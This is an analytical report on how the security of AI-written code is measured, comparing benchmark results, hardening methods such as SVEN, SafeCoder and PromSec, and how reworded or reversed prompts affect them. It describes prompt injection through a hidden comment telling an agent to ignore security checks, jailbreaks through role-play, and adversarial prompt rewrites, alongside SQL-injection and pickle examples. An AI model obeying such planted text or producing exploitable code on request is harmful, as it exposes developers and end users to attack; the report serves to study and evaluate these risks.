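# Do tests on benign prompts overstate the security of AI-written code? Adversarial prompts and worst-case criteria

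## What a benign prompt is, and why security might need more than an average

An AI code assistant is a language model, or a tool built on one, that writes software from a request in ordinary language. Early assistants completed a line or a function while a programmer typed. Newer coding agents read a whole project, edit its files and run the result. Researchers have measured the security of the code these tools write since at least 2021, nearly always with benign prompts, which are cooperative requests for ordinary code that contain nothing meant to produce insecure or malicious output. Critics argue that such tests make the models look safer than they are, because real prompts may be careless, manipulated or hostile.

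This debate involves two kinds of bad output. Vulnerable code does its job but contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. Malicious code, such as spyware, is meant to do harm. Tests with benign prompts check for vulnerable code.

### How a security test works

Suppose a developer asks for a function that removes an email address from a mailing list. Here are two possible answers in Python:

```python
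# Version A
db.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Version B
db.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Both lines send a command in SQL, the language most databases use, and given an ordinary address, each deletes one row. Version A pastes whatever the visitor typed into the command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes it into a command to delete every row where the address is empty or where 1 equals 1, which is all of them. Version B sends the address separately, as data, so the database looks for a subscriber with that exact address and finds none. The flaw in version A is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness. A CVE number instead identifies one published flaw in one product.

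In a security test, researchers set up this situation on purpose. They choose a task in which a natural answer could contain a known weakness and write a prompt for it. Many then collect several outputs, since a model may write version A the first time and version B the next. A checker sorts the outputs by whether they contain the weakness, and the researchers report a percentage.

Test results depend heavily on the checker. A static analyser, such as CodeQL or Bandit, looks for flaws in code without running it. It applies a set of rules, one of which might flag any query that contains text from a visitor. The same rules can be used for many tasks, which saves work, but analysers raise false alarms and miss real flaws, as von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoBaxBuilder*. Other checkers run the program. A unit test for the mailing list would add two subscribers, remove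 one and confirm that the other is still there. Both versions pass this test. An exploit test sends what an attacker would send, here the crafted text, and checks whether the table is now empty.

A successful exploit proves that a program has a vulnerability, but a failed one doesn't prove that the program is secure, because a different attack might succeed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) explains that exploit tests therefore give only an upper bound on security. That bound can be loose. When von Arx and colleagues had a language model write a second set of exploits for an existing benchmark, the new set marked more than twice as many of the same programs as insecure.

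The percentage also comes in two versions. The security rate is the share of outputs in which the chosen checker finds no flaw, whether or not the code works. An empty function counts as secure because it contains no injectable query. The secure-and-functional rate is the share of outputs that both do the task and pass the security checks. Code that works but is insecure should worry a developer most, and *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "correct but exploitable".

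Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), which examined GitHub Copilot while it was still a technical preview. They wrote 89 short unfinished programs, each open to one particular weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. After discarding those that would not compile, they searched the remaining 1,689 programs, mostly with CodeQL, only for the weakness each scenario was about. About 40% had it. In one scenario, much like the mailing-list example, 8 of 12 valid completions were open to SQL injection, though the one Copilot ranked first was safe. The study did not check whether the programs worked. The 40% figure was not an estimate for all Copilot code, since every scenario lent itself to a weakness. The model is long out of date, but later studies still follow much the same steps.

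### The worst-case claim

In a short position paper, *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that "security is a worst-case property" and that average performance on benign inputs "creates a false sense of safety". In their view, a system that fails under adversarial prompts is not secure at all. An adversarial prompt, in this debate, is one that someone has written or altered, wholly or in part, to make the model produce insecure or malicious code.

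The reasoning comes from ordinary computer security. A benchmark tests code on a sample of inputs, but an attacker can choose the input that breaks it. Almost nobody who leaves a mailing list types `' OR '1'='1`, so version A could run for years on normal traffic and score close to 100% on a random sample of real addresses. That score would be accurate but useless for judging security, because an attacker who wants to wipe the table would type that string deliberately.

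Tessa and colleagues apply the same argument to the model that wrote the program, where the input is the prompt and the output is code. If a model writes safe code for 99 phrasings of a request and code vulnerable to injection for the hundredth, its 99% average doesn't predict what will happen when someone searches for the hundredth.

This move up a level raises the first doubt, which is who the adversary would be. Someone attacking the mailing list types an email address, but the developer types the prompt, and a developer rarely wants insecure code. An exploit test on a benign prompt already accounts for a hostile visitor. It also assumes that the developer is friendly, as most are.

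Tessa and colleagues name ambiguous specifications, poisoning in the software supply chain, and end users who try to get round safeguards. This list includes both attackers and people who are just vague, and an argument about an opponent who searches for the worst input does not obviously apply to someone who enters it by accident. They also present the fragility of these models as a hypothesis. In the paper's one worked example of rewording, they rephrased a prompt the way a student might, and the security rate of SafeCoder, a model trained to write safer code, fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they describe as minor sensitivity.

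### Where a bad prompt comes from

Whether the worst-case argument applies depends on who made the prompt bad and why. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control, what they want and what counts as success. Bad prompts have four main sources, two of which involve no attacker.

Honest users can cause insecure code through careless or unusual wording. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a project whose instruction file told the agent to protect a secret access key with a Caesar cipher, a simple code that shifts each character by a fixed amount. The developer believed this would make the key safe to store in the project's files. The agent followed the instruction, and the key was exposed. The prompt is still benign by the definition above, because it was not meant to produce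 insecure code.

Insecure code already in a project can lead an agent to write more of it, even when the request is faultless. An agent reads parts of the project before it writes, and whatever it reads becomes part of its prompt. If the other pages of a website build their queries the way version A does, the prompt may contain insecure examples. Sun and colleagues tested five frontier agents on real C and C++ projects, and all five wrote less secure code when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. They deliberately excluded code that an attacker had planted.

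In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in text that the model reads while it works for someone else. An agent that reads a shared codebase or a reply from another service takes in whatever someone has left there. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a comment in a shared codebase with a hidden order to ignore all security checks. The developer is honest and is among the victims, but an attacker chooses the input, so the worst-case argument applies directly.

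The last source is a user who wants malicious code. Developers train language models to refuse requests for software such as spyware, and a user may try to get past the refusal, for instance by asking the model to play an unethical programmer. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. In this case the user is the attacker, and the victim may never have used the assistant. Such a test measures how firmly a model refuses, not the quality of the code it writes for honest users.

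Poisoned training data, where someone slips bad examples into the data a model learns from, alters the model rather than the prompt. The rest of this report does not cover it.

### How frontier models do on benign prompts

A false sense of safety requires good scores. On most of the demanding recent tests, frontier models do not get them.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole web backends, the server side of web applications, rather than single functions. Models write 28 backends in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks, and experts wrote the exploits. Of the programs written by OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, 62% worked. The exploits succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. Von Arx and colleagues later added 40 backends as AutoBaxBench, with tests and exploits that a language model drafts and refines by running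 them.

SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has agents write code in existing Python projects, at places where the maintainers once fixed a published security flaw. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it has the flaw. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) includes one set of SusVibes results. Another comes from Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents and keeps a public league table on an extended version of the benchmark. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports the table's leader in September.

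*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) covers more languages. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks: fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a source tree from scratch. The specifications describe what the software must do and don't mention security. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much more favorable result for an agent tested on 48 tasks created for the paper, with a prompt that asked only for working code.

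| Benchmark | Model, and agent where there is one | Functional | Secure and functional | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% | von Arx and colleagues |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% | von Arx and colleagues |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 93% | 28% | *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* |
| SusVibes, extended | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87% | 37% | Compagna |
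| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | about 90% | 25% | Wu and colleagues |
| 48 held-out tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 94% | 87% | *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* |

The functional rates all lie between 81% and 94%, but the secure-and-functional rates run from 25% to 87%. On the latter measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores 60% on one benchmark and 36% on another of the same design. An average over benign prompts evidently depends as much on the choice of tasks and exploits as on the model. Wu and colleagues ranked their public vulnerabilities by difficulty and chose the hardest, so their 25% does not estimate how much everyday AI-written code is safe. In tests like theirs, the requests are worded benignly, but the tasks are already chosen in a rather adversarial way.

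The scores are also changing. In the spring of 2026, the best pair on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor, scored 24.0%. Claude Fable 5.0 later scored 19.6%, and its successor, 5.1, reached 37.4% in September. These figures exclude solutions that the model appeared to recall from its training data. Including them would raise Fable 5.1's score to 41.3%. Endor Labs also instructs its agents to follow security best practices, which makes its prompts a little more favorable to security than a bare request for a feature.

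Wu and colleagues reran four of their six agents with one sentence added to every task, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both secure and functional rose from about 25% to 46%. Two other agents gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. The lack of a security instruction therefore explains part of the low scores, but much of the shortfall remains when the instruction is added.

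One case from the same benchmark shows how a capable agent can write code that works but is insecure. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives, and the specification required the service to read each entry as YAML, a common text format for data. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines, compiled them, wrote its own 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the YAML loader it had chosen would create any kind of object that an uploaded file specified. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader and passed all the tests.

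The agents did best on weaknesses that routine, local checks can prevent. In memory safety, where a typical defence is to check that an index lies inside an array, 34.3% of attempts were secure and functional. For information exposure, where the programmer must decide which data to withhold, 0.7% were. That low figure is arguably due in part to the specification, since an agent has to guess an unwritten policy. But the security reminder hardly helped with these weaknesses either, and a developer who has never thought about the policy will not write it into the prompt.

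Deng and colleagues studied deployed software rather than benchmarks. They collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable, then randomly sampled 200 of the live web applications among them. AI auditors proposed vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers confirmed each one by hand. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities in total, with at least one in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity.

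The researchers also traced the causes. In 658 cases, more than half, the code broke a rule of safe programming that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as escaping text from outside before putting it into a web page. Only 9 cases came from an insecure instruction, like the Caesar cipher, though the researchers could see such instructions only where they survived in the project's files. The study had no matching sample of applications written by people, so it cannot show that AI does worse than a hurried amateur. It does show that ordinary requests, with no attacker influencing the prompt, put a lot of exploitable software on the public internet. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Georgia Tech researchers traced at least 35 of the CVEs disclosed in March 2026 to AI-generated code, up from 6 in January, though growing use of the tools could account for much of that rise.

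Figures like these would not give anyone a false sense of security, so that criticism of benign tests hardly applies to frontier agents in the harder tests. Tessa and colleagues direct it at hardened models, which their developers have trained, steered or wrapped to write fewer vulnerabilities. Developers of the five hardening methods that the position paper reviews often report security rates above 80% on benign prompts.

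## How hardened models earn high security scores on benign prompts

Hardened models get high security scores on benign prompts. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three hardening methods. Using ordinary prompts and each method's original test, they measured security rates of 93.7% for SVEN, 89% for SafeCoder and 88% for PromSec. On a benchmark that also checks whether the code works, the best of the three produced secure, working code 13.3% of the time.

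Neither measurement involved an attack, so adversarial prompts cannot explain the difference. Most of the difference comes from how researchers score the code, and some comes from the small, old models these methods use.

### How the three methods work

SVEN, from He and Vechev's *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), steers a language model without changing the model itself. A language model writes a program in small pieces called tokens. For every token it computes a set of internal numbers, the hidden state, and it uses all the earlier hidden states to pick the next token. SVEN puts a short series of extra hidden states, called a prefix, in front of the prompt. SVEN learns these states in training. They correspond to no actual words and add only about 0.1% to the model's parameters. One prefix steers the model towards secure code, and another steers it towards vulnerable code.

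The training data came from 803 security fixes in public projects. Each fix supplies a function before and after the repair, and He and Vechev checked the pairs by hand. Most of the text is identical in the two versions, so the training objective treats changed and unchanged tokens differently:

total loss = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL

The first two terms apply only to the changed tokens. L_LM makes the repaired version likely under the secure prefix, and L_CT widens the difference between the two prefixes. L_KL applies to the remaining tokens and penalises departures from the original model's predictions, which should keep the code working. The weights control the trade-off between security and function. When He and Vechev raised w_CT above 4, security stayed high but many more programs failed, so they settled on 4.

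SafeCoder, from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024), changes the model's own weights by adding security examples to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In one example, a function creates an encryption key, with 2048 bits in the secure version and 1024 in the insecure one. Training raises the probability of "2048" and applies a penalty of −log(1 − p) to "1024", where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9 but only 0.1 at p = 0.1, so it is largest where the model is most likely to write the insecure version. Training also includes ordinary programming exercises so that the model keeps its other skills.

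To collect training examples, He and colleagues filtered 145 million GitHub commits and kept those where CodeQL found a weakness before the change and none after it. They then added SVEN's examples. They also used CodeQL to score the finished model.

PromSec leaves the model alone and rewrites the prompt. Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, built it as a loop:

1. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo by default, writes a program from the user's prompt.
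2. A static analyser counts the weaknesses. For Python this is Bandit. If the count is zero, the loop ends and the user gets the program.
3. Otherwise PromSec turns the program into a graph of its possible execution paths. A second neural network alters the graph, having learned to reduce the number of warnings while keeping the graph similar to the original.
4. PromSec converts the altered graph back into code and asks the language model what prompt could have produced it.
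5. The new prompt goes back to step 1, for up to 20 rounds in the main experiments.

In their developers' tests, SVEN raised the security rate of CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 59.1% to 92.3%, and SafeCoder brought CodeLlama-7B to 91.2%, compared with 66.6% after ordinary instruction tuning. The audit's rates of 93.7% and 89% are close to these, so the original results replicate, but this does not establish what the rates measure.

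### How a security rate can rise without safer code

To evaluate SVEN, He and Vechev sampled 25 completions of each unfinished program. They discarded duplicates and completions that would not compile, then ran a CodeQL query for the one weakness each scenario covered. They calculated the security rate over the remaining programs.

Fu, Baker and colleagues point out two problems with this measure in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024). Removing duplicates distorts the rate. A model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once scores 50%, although a developer would get the secure one only a tenth of the time. The larger problem is that nobody checks whether the remaining programs do the task. In one scenario, the code should test whether a web address responds, but SVEN filled in the function with only comments, which counts as secure, as an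 empty function would.

Another scenario is the mailing list from the start of this report. SVEN passed the address separately, as version B does, but the command it sent to the database was just `SELECT ?`, which doesn't delete anyone from the list. The code contains no vulnerability for CodeQL to flag. On this prompt, SVEN's secure-and-functional rate was 74 points below the unhardened model's, even though its security rate was at least as high.

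All three methods were checked for whether the code still worked, but mostly on other tasks. SVEN and SafeCoder were tested on general programming exercises such as HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. SVEN lowered the share of HumanEval problems that CodeGen solved on the first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%, and SafeCoder lowered CodeLlama-7B's share from 36.8% to 35.9%. These losses are small, but the exercises hardly touch on security, so a model can keep sorting lists correctly while learning to leave out the database command whenever a prompt mentions a database.

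Nazzal and Khreishah relied mainly on the similarity between the graphs of the original and repaired programs. They also ran 20 specially designed programs on random inputs before and after repair, and all 20 behaved the same. This is direct evidence that repair preserved the programs' behavior, but the sample was small and convenient.

Flaws that static analysers miss also raise the rate. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) compared three analysers and two language models used as judges, and found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. According to the position paper by Tessa and colleagues, the other two analysers in that study, Bearer and Bandit, gave security scores 25% lower than CodeQL's. A developer who reports only CodeQL results is therefore, perhaps unknowingly, using a more lenient test than Bearer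 or Bandit.

Sometimes the analysers disagree because the question has no clear answer. For example, Dai and colleagues say CodeQL overlooked a flaw in a function that runs a user-supplied backup script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the supplied script. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can supply the script, which neither the prompt nor the code specifies.

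The error grows when the same analyser is used both to guide a method and to evaluate it. PromSec's loop stops as soon as Bandit reports no issues, and the security score is also the number of issues Bandit reports. The search therefore ends at any program for which Bandit reports none, whether the program is safe, broken or flawed in a way that Bandit doesn't check for.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared several analyser-guided methods with unguided models on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks. Guidance significantly raised the share of working programs that drew no warnings in all 12 comparisons. But a separate judge, which the researchers had validated against human annotations, confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

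### Two programs from the audit

Two of the audit's case studies show problems that programs rated secure can have. The first concerns CWE-252, a failure to check what a function returns. The program has to read data from a web request and handle missing or invalid input. The request object keeps its data in an attribute called `form`, but PromSec's program calls `request.get('data', None)`, as if the request were a Python dictionary. The object has no `get` method, so Python stops with an error when the test runs. Tessa and colleagues report that CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o, a language model they used as a judge, all rated this program secure.

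The three judges were right in a narrow sense. The function crashes on every such request before it handles any data, so an attacker gains nothing from it. Code like this makes a hardening method look better than it is, but the developer would discover the crash on the first run, so the code is unlikely to reach the public and harm anyone.

The second case is more dangerous. It concerns CWE-502, the unsafe loading of stored objects. A function called `confirmAuth` has to read a login token from a web request. Without its error handling, SVEN's program amounts to this:

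```python
raw = base64.b64decode(headers["AuthToken"])
return cPickle.loads(raw)
```

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects to a file. A pickle can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so anyone who can send this server a token can run commands on it. GPT-4o flagged the program, but CodeQL reported no vulnerability. CodeQL looks for a path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, and Tessa and colleagues explain in the position paper that it failed to follow the path in the program's error-handling block.

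According to the audit's main text and the position paper, Bandit flagged the use of pickle, but the log in the audit's appendix shows zero Bandit warnings for the same program. CodeQL missed the flaw either way, but this discrepancy makes the case weak evidence that a second analyser would have caught it.

The program also failed its unit test, but this had little to do with SVEN. The prompt contained instructions to decode the token and load it with cPickle. The test instead uses a JSON token with a cryptographic signature, which is not mentioned in the prompt. To pass, the function must also return a particular English sentence when the token is forged, where most programmers would raise an exception. Probably no program written from this prompt alone could pass. Like the developer's request for a Caesar cipher, the prompt also specified the insecure operation by name.

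### The joint test on CodeSecEval

Both tasks come from CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks that cover 44 types of vulnerability. Each task has a description, an insecure program, a secure reference solution and unit tests that check function and security together. For code completion, Tessa and colleagues drew ten outputs for each of 67 prompts. They counted missing and empty outputs as failures. The table gives their results without any attack, as percentages of the expected outputs. The last row gives the remainder.

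| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Secure and functional in unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No output | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude from these numbers that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The arithmetic is correct, since 98.5 is about 7 times 13.3 and 64.8 is about 21 times 3.0. But the two numbers in each ratio measure different things. CodeQL doesn't check whether a program works, and a program that crashes has failed, but the crash doesn't make it vulnerable. The ratio is better read as how much a developer would overestimate the code by taking "secure" to mean "secure and usable".

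The first row also makes the drop in security look larger than it is. SVEN's security rate seems to fall from 93.7% on its own test to 66.3% here, but the 66.3% is a share of all expected outputs, and a fifth of those are missing. CodeQL passed 84% of the programs that SVEN did produce. For SafeCoder the figure is 88%, almost the same as its 89% on the original test.

The table confirms that CodeQL passes broken code. It flagged only 13.1% of SVEN's expected outputs, while 46.0% did not run correctly. Even if every flagged program was broken, half of the programs that CodeQL passed would be broken too. The same calculation for PromSec gives at least 59%.

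Crashes explain only part of the shortfall. Among the programs that ran, 17% of SVEN's, 8% of SafeCoder's and 33% of PromSec's passed the unit tests. The rest were vulnerable or gave wrong results, and the published categories don't separate the two. They also don't show how many tasks had a test that matched its prompt as poorly as the one for `confirmAuth`. In another of the audit's cases, PromSec wrote a sound script that created a 2048-bit key, but it also failed because it lacked the function name that the test called. PromSec is prone to this error because each round replaces the user's prompt with a guessed one, which can omit a required name.

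GPT-4o's verdicts are much closer to the unit test results than the analysers' verdicts are, and Tessa and colleagues treat this as a sign that GPT-4o's verdicts are more realistic. But GPT-4o and the tests can both accept few programs without accepting the same ones. GPT-4o accepted more than three times as many of SafeCoder's outputs as the tests did, and it passed the program that crashed on every request.

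The researchers also report a stricter "consensus" rate, the share of programs that satisfy GPT-4o, both analysers and the unit tests. It is 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These numbers cannot be right as described, because the share of programs that pass every check cannot exceed the share that pass the unit tests. The SVEN and SafeCoder figures nearly match GPT-4o's own rates and may come from them. The unit-test row is safer to use.

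### Why an earlier joint test gave a higher figure

Fu and colleagues had already tested SVEN for security and function together, on a benchmark of their own called CodeGuard+. Their main measure is secure-pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs passes both the unit tests and the security checks. If a model writes n programs for a prompt and s of them pass both, the measure for that prompt is

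secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For k = 1 this reduces to s/n, the ordinary secure-and-functional rate. SVEN's security rate on this benchmark was 71.91%, and its secure-pass@1 was 29.14%.

That is still five times the 5.8% in the audit, and the two benchmarks differ in ways that tend to raise the higher number. Fu and colleagues rewrote their 91 prompts so that programs could be tested fairly. The mailing-list prompt asked the model to "unsubscribe" an address, and they added that this meant deleting the address. They also replaced outdated libraries and left out prompts that were too open-ended to test.

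Their unit tests check only function, while CodeQL and a second analyser, Sonar, check security, so code with a flaw that both analysers miss counts as secure. CodeSecEval's tests check for the flaw directly, and some require a particular design that the prompt doesn't mention. The 29.14% is therefore probably somewhat too high and the 5.8% probably too low, and neither estimates how SVEN would perform in everyday use. Both are far below the security rates on the same benchmarks.

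### Does hardening break the code?

Tessa and colleagues infer from their joint test that security interventions "systematically compromise functionality". The test can't support this because it doesn't include the same models without hardening. The audit lists HumanEval scores for unhardened CodeGen, but it reports CodeSecEval results only for hardened systems. CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters solves only 14% of HumanEval's short exercises on the first attempt, so it would write many broken programs with or without SVEN.

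The audit's token limits may have added to the failures. Tessa and colleagues limited SVEN to 300 new tokens per answer and SafeCoder to 256, which could cut off longer functions.

Fu and colleagues did include the unhardened model, under the same sampling settings:

| On CodeGuard+ | CodeGen-2.7B | CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% | +18.26 points |
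| Functional | 49.89% | 42.95% | −6.94 points |
| Secure and functional | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 points |
| Secure, among functional programs | 40.86% | 51.80% | +10.94 points |

SVEN broke some code, raising the failure rate by 7 points to 57%, but about half of the outputs already failed before hardening. SVEN also made working programs more secure. The two effects nearly cancel, so the real improvement is 3 points, not the 18 that the security rate suggests. For this method, this 15-point difference is the best available measure of how much the scoring overstates the benefit of hardening. The fall from 71.91% to 29.14%, which Tessa and colleagues cite in the position paper, also reflects CodeGen's high failure rate before hardening.

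The same experiment shows how much the base model matters. StarCoder2-3B, a slightly larger and newer model with no hardening, generated code that was both secure and functional in 38.88% of cases, almost ten percentage points above CodeGen with SVEN.

Hardening can also raise the secure-and-functional rate by much more than 3 points. Fu and colleagues tried constrained decoding, which forces certain phrases into the program as the model writes it and blocks others. For example, a program that uses an array must include a check that the index is within bounds. With their better sampling method, this raised CodeGen's secure-and-functional rate from 33.77% to 51.25% and barely changed the share of working programs. However, a person who already knows which weakness to expect must write the constraints for each prompt. On CodeLlama-34B, the secure-and-functional rate rose by about 12 points,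 but the share of working programs fell by about the same amount.

Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and the CodeGuard+ decoding technique on two much larger task sets, each with more than 1,000 tasks. They compared every hardened model with its base model. They gave partial credit so that a nearly correct program would not count as a complete failure. A program that draws a security warning scores 0, and any other program scores (e^p − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of unit tests it passes. For example, a program that draws no warning and passes half its tests scores 0.38.

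Even by this more forgiving measure, many of the combinations did worse than the base model alone. The researchers found that the methods often deleted the vulnerable lines without replacing them, or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite alone wrote a working program with three path vulnerabilities, but with the decoding technique added, it wrote only the import lines and the function's first line.

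So hardening does break code for some methods and models, although the audit's joint test cannot establish this. The evidence is clearest for PromSec. Lunghi and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a more capable open model, with tasks from CodeSecEval's other subset. The share of programs that worked fell from 72.9% without PromSec to 37.1% with it. The published release of PromSec lacks a trained repair network, so they trained one following the original procedure. Three of the researchers also worked on the audit, but this study included the baseline that the audit lacked.

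### Stronger models

None of these studies applies SVEN or SafeCoder to a frontier model. Both methods need access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. Methods that work through the prompt are easier to test on newer systems.

Lunghi and colleagues developed Steering, which runs the static analyser Semgrep after each line the model writes. When Semgrep raises a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the largest of their three models, the share of RiskyPy programs that were both secure and functional rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. A capable model can evidently apply security advice without breaking the program, but the two Qwen2.5 models often broke it when the fix required them to restructure the code.

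RiskyPy is the most favourable benchmark for such a method because it includes only tasks on which analysers raise warnings. Much of the improvement may not depend on the analyser. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reached 63.5% just by criticising and revising its own work, though it used about ten times as many tokens as Steering. No method beat the unguided model on all three benchmarks in the study.

On BaxBench, the set of web backends, the analyser's advice led models to break the servers they were writing. The specification requires each server to accept connections from outside its own machine so that the tests can reach it, but Semgrep flags this as a weakness. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the setting that allows this, although their instructions gave the task priority over the warning. The tests could not reach the finished server, so the functional tests failed, and so did the exploits.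 Even an exploit test will score such a server as secure unless someone also checks that it works.

Better programming ability limits this error. When one checker judges one set of outputs, the security rate can exceed the secure-and-functional rate by at most the share of programs that are broken. That share was 57% for CodeGen with SVEN on CodeGuard+, and between 6% and 19% for the frontier models in the previous section's table. These models' low scores come mostly from programs that work but are vulnerable.

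Even capable models write code with flaws that the checker misses. On the CodeSecEval tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, all with benign prompts, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed the security tests. Many of those weaknesses have no telltale pattern in the text of the code.

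## What reworded and reversed prompts do to hardened models

Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on ordinary prompts, then on altered versions of them. In the audit's abstract, they call the result a collapse, reporting that only 3% to 17% of outputs are both secure and functional under adversarial conditions. Most of that collapse is already present with the unaltered prompts. The attacks lower some scores, but they also leave many prompts unanswered, and at least some of the altered prompts no longer explain what the code should do.

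### How the attacks work

The threat model assumes an outsider who can send prompts to a deployed service, such as an editor plugin, but cannot see or change the model's weights. This attacker succeeds if the model writes insecure code, whether or not the code works. Tessa and colleagues accept that such code may not hurt the person who asked for it. They are concerned about the provider's reputation and about other users of a shared service, whose completions might pick up hidden text. In their experiments, they put the altered text directly into the prompt instead of testing whether completions would pick it up.

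GPT-4o wrote the alterations, which fall into five main families:

- Novice phrasing replaces the description of the task with an informal question in a student's voice.
- Reversed advice turns good security practice into its opposite, for example "disable input validation".
- Sparse comments leave a single comment in the code, which some runs also reword as a short question.
- Misleading comments either praise the code as secure or mention insecure practices. Only PromSec received these.
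- Dead code adds lines that never run, up to 200 of them. This also went only to PromSec.

Tessa and colleagues present these as changes that developers might make by accident or attackers on purpose. It is hard to believe that developers would arrive at the novice phrasing by accident, because GPT-4o's instructions named the weakness and asked for a natural-sounding student request that could plausibly lead a model to produce vulnerable code. The result is an adversarial prompt in a student's voice, which is little evidence of how students write. The sparse question is a fairer test of innocent wording, because GPT-4o only had to turn an existing comment into a short question and its instructions did not mention a flaw.

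### Results on each method's own test

On SVEN's original scenarios, checked with CodeQL, reversed advice lowered the security rate from 93.7% to about 81%. Novice phrasing lowered it by 9 percentage points and the sparse question by 2.

SafeCoder's rate fell less, from 89.0% to 80.6% under reversed advice and to 86.3% under novice phrasing. It scored 86.8% with a single comment giving an instruction and 86.4% with that comment reworded as a question.

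In their audit, Tessa and colleagues call SafeCoder "highly susceptible" to such changes, but their position paper describes the sensitivity as minor, which fits the numbers better. They ran each of these tests once, with a fixed random seed, and treated the outputs as having no variance. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but a different seed would produce different programs, so some of a 2-point or 3-point difference may be chance.

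The audit has no results for the unhardened models under the same attacks. The developers' tests on ordinary prompts give a rough baseline, with CodeGen scoring 59.1% without SVEN and CodeLlama scoring 66.6% without SafeCoder's security training. Both hardened models scored well above those figures even under reversed advice, which removed a little over a third of the gain from hardening in each case. The true loss is probably smaller, since reversed advice would presumably have lowered the unhardened models' scores too.

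Reversed advice raised the security rate from 35.2% to 46.3% when SVEN used its other prefix, the one for vulnerable code. The unfamiliar comments probably weaken the effect of whichever prefix is active, so the model writes code closer to what it would have written without one. If the comments had simply led the model to write insecure code, the rate should have fallen. Tessa and colleagues take a similar view, that SVEN's steering isn't independent of the base model's habits. This is a weakness, but it doesn't give an attacker much control over the output.

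PromSec's security rate was 88% on the original inputs and rose under all nine alterations, including to 90% with novice phrasing, 95% with reversed advice and 98% with 200 lines of unused functions. Tessa and colleagues attribute this to PromSec's repair loop, because a more confusing input triggers more rounds of repair, and each round may remove more warnings.

They also doubt that the rise is real, because the score comes from Bandit alone and at this stage nobody had checked whether the repaired programs still worked. The explanation is untested, because the results list security rates but not the number of rounds. PromSec produced only one program per prompt, using a language model whose answers vary, so a rise of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

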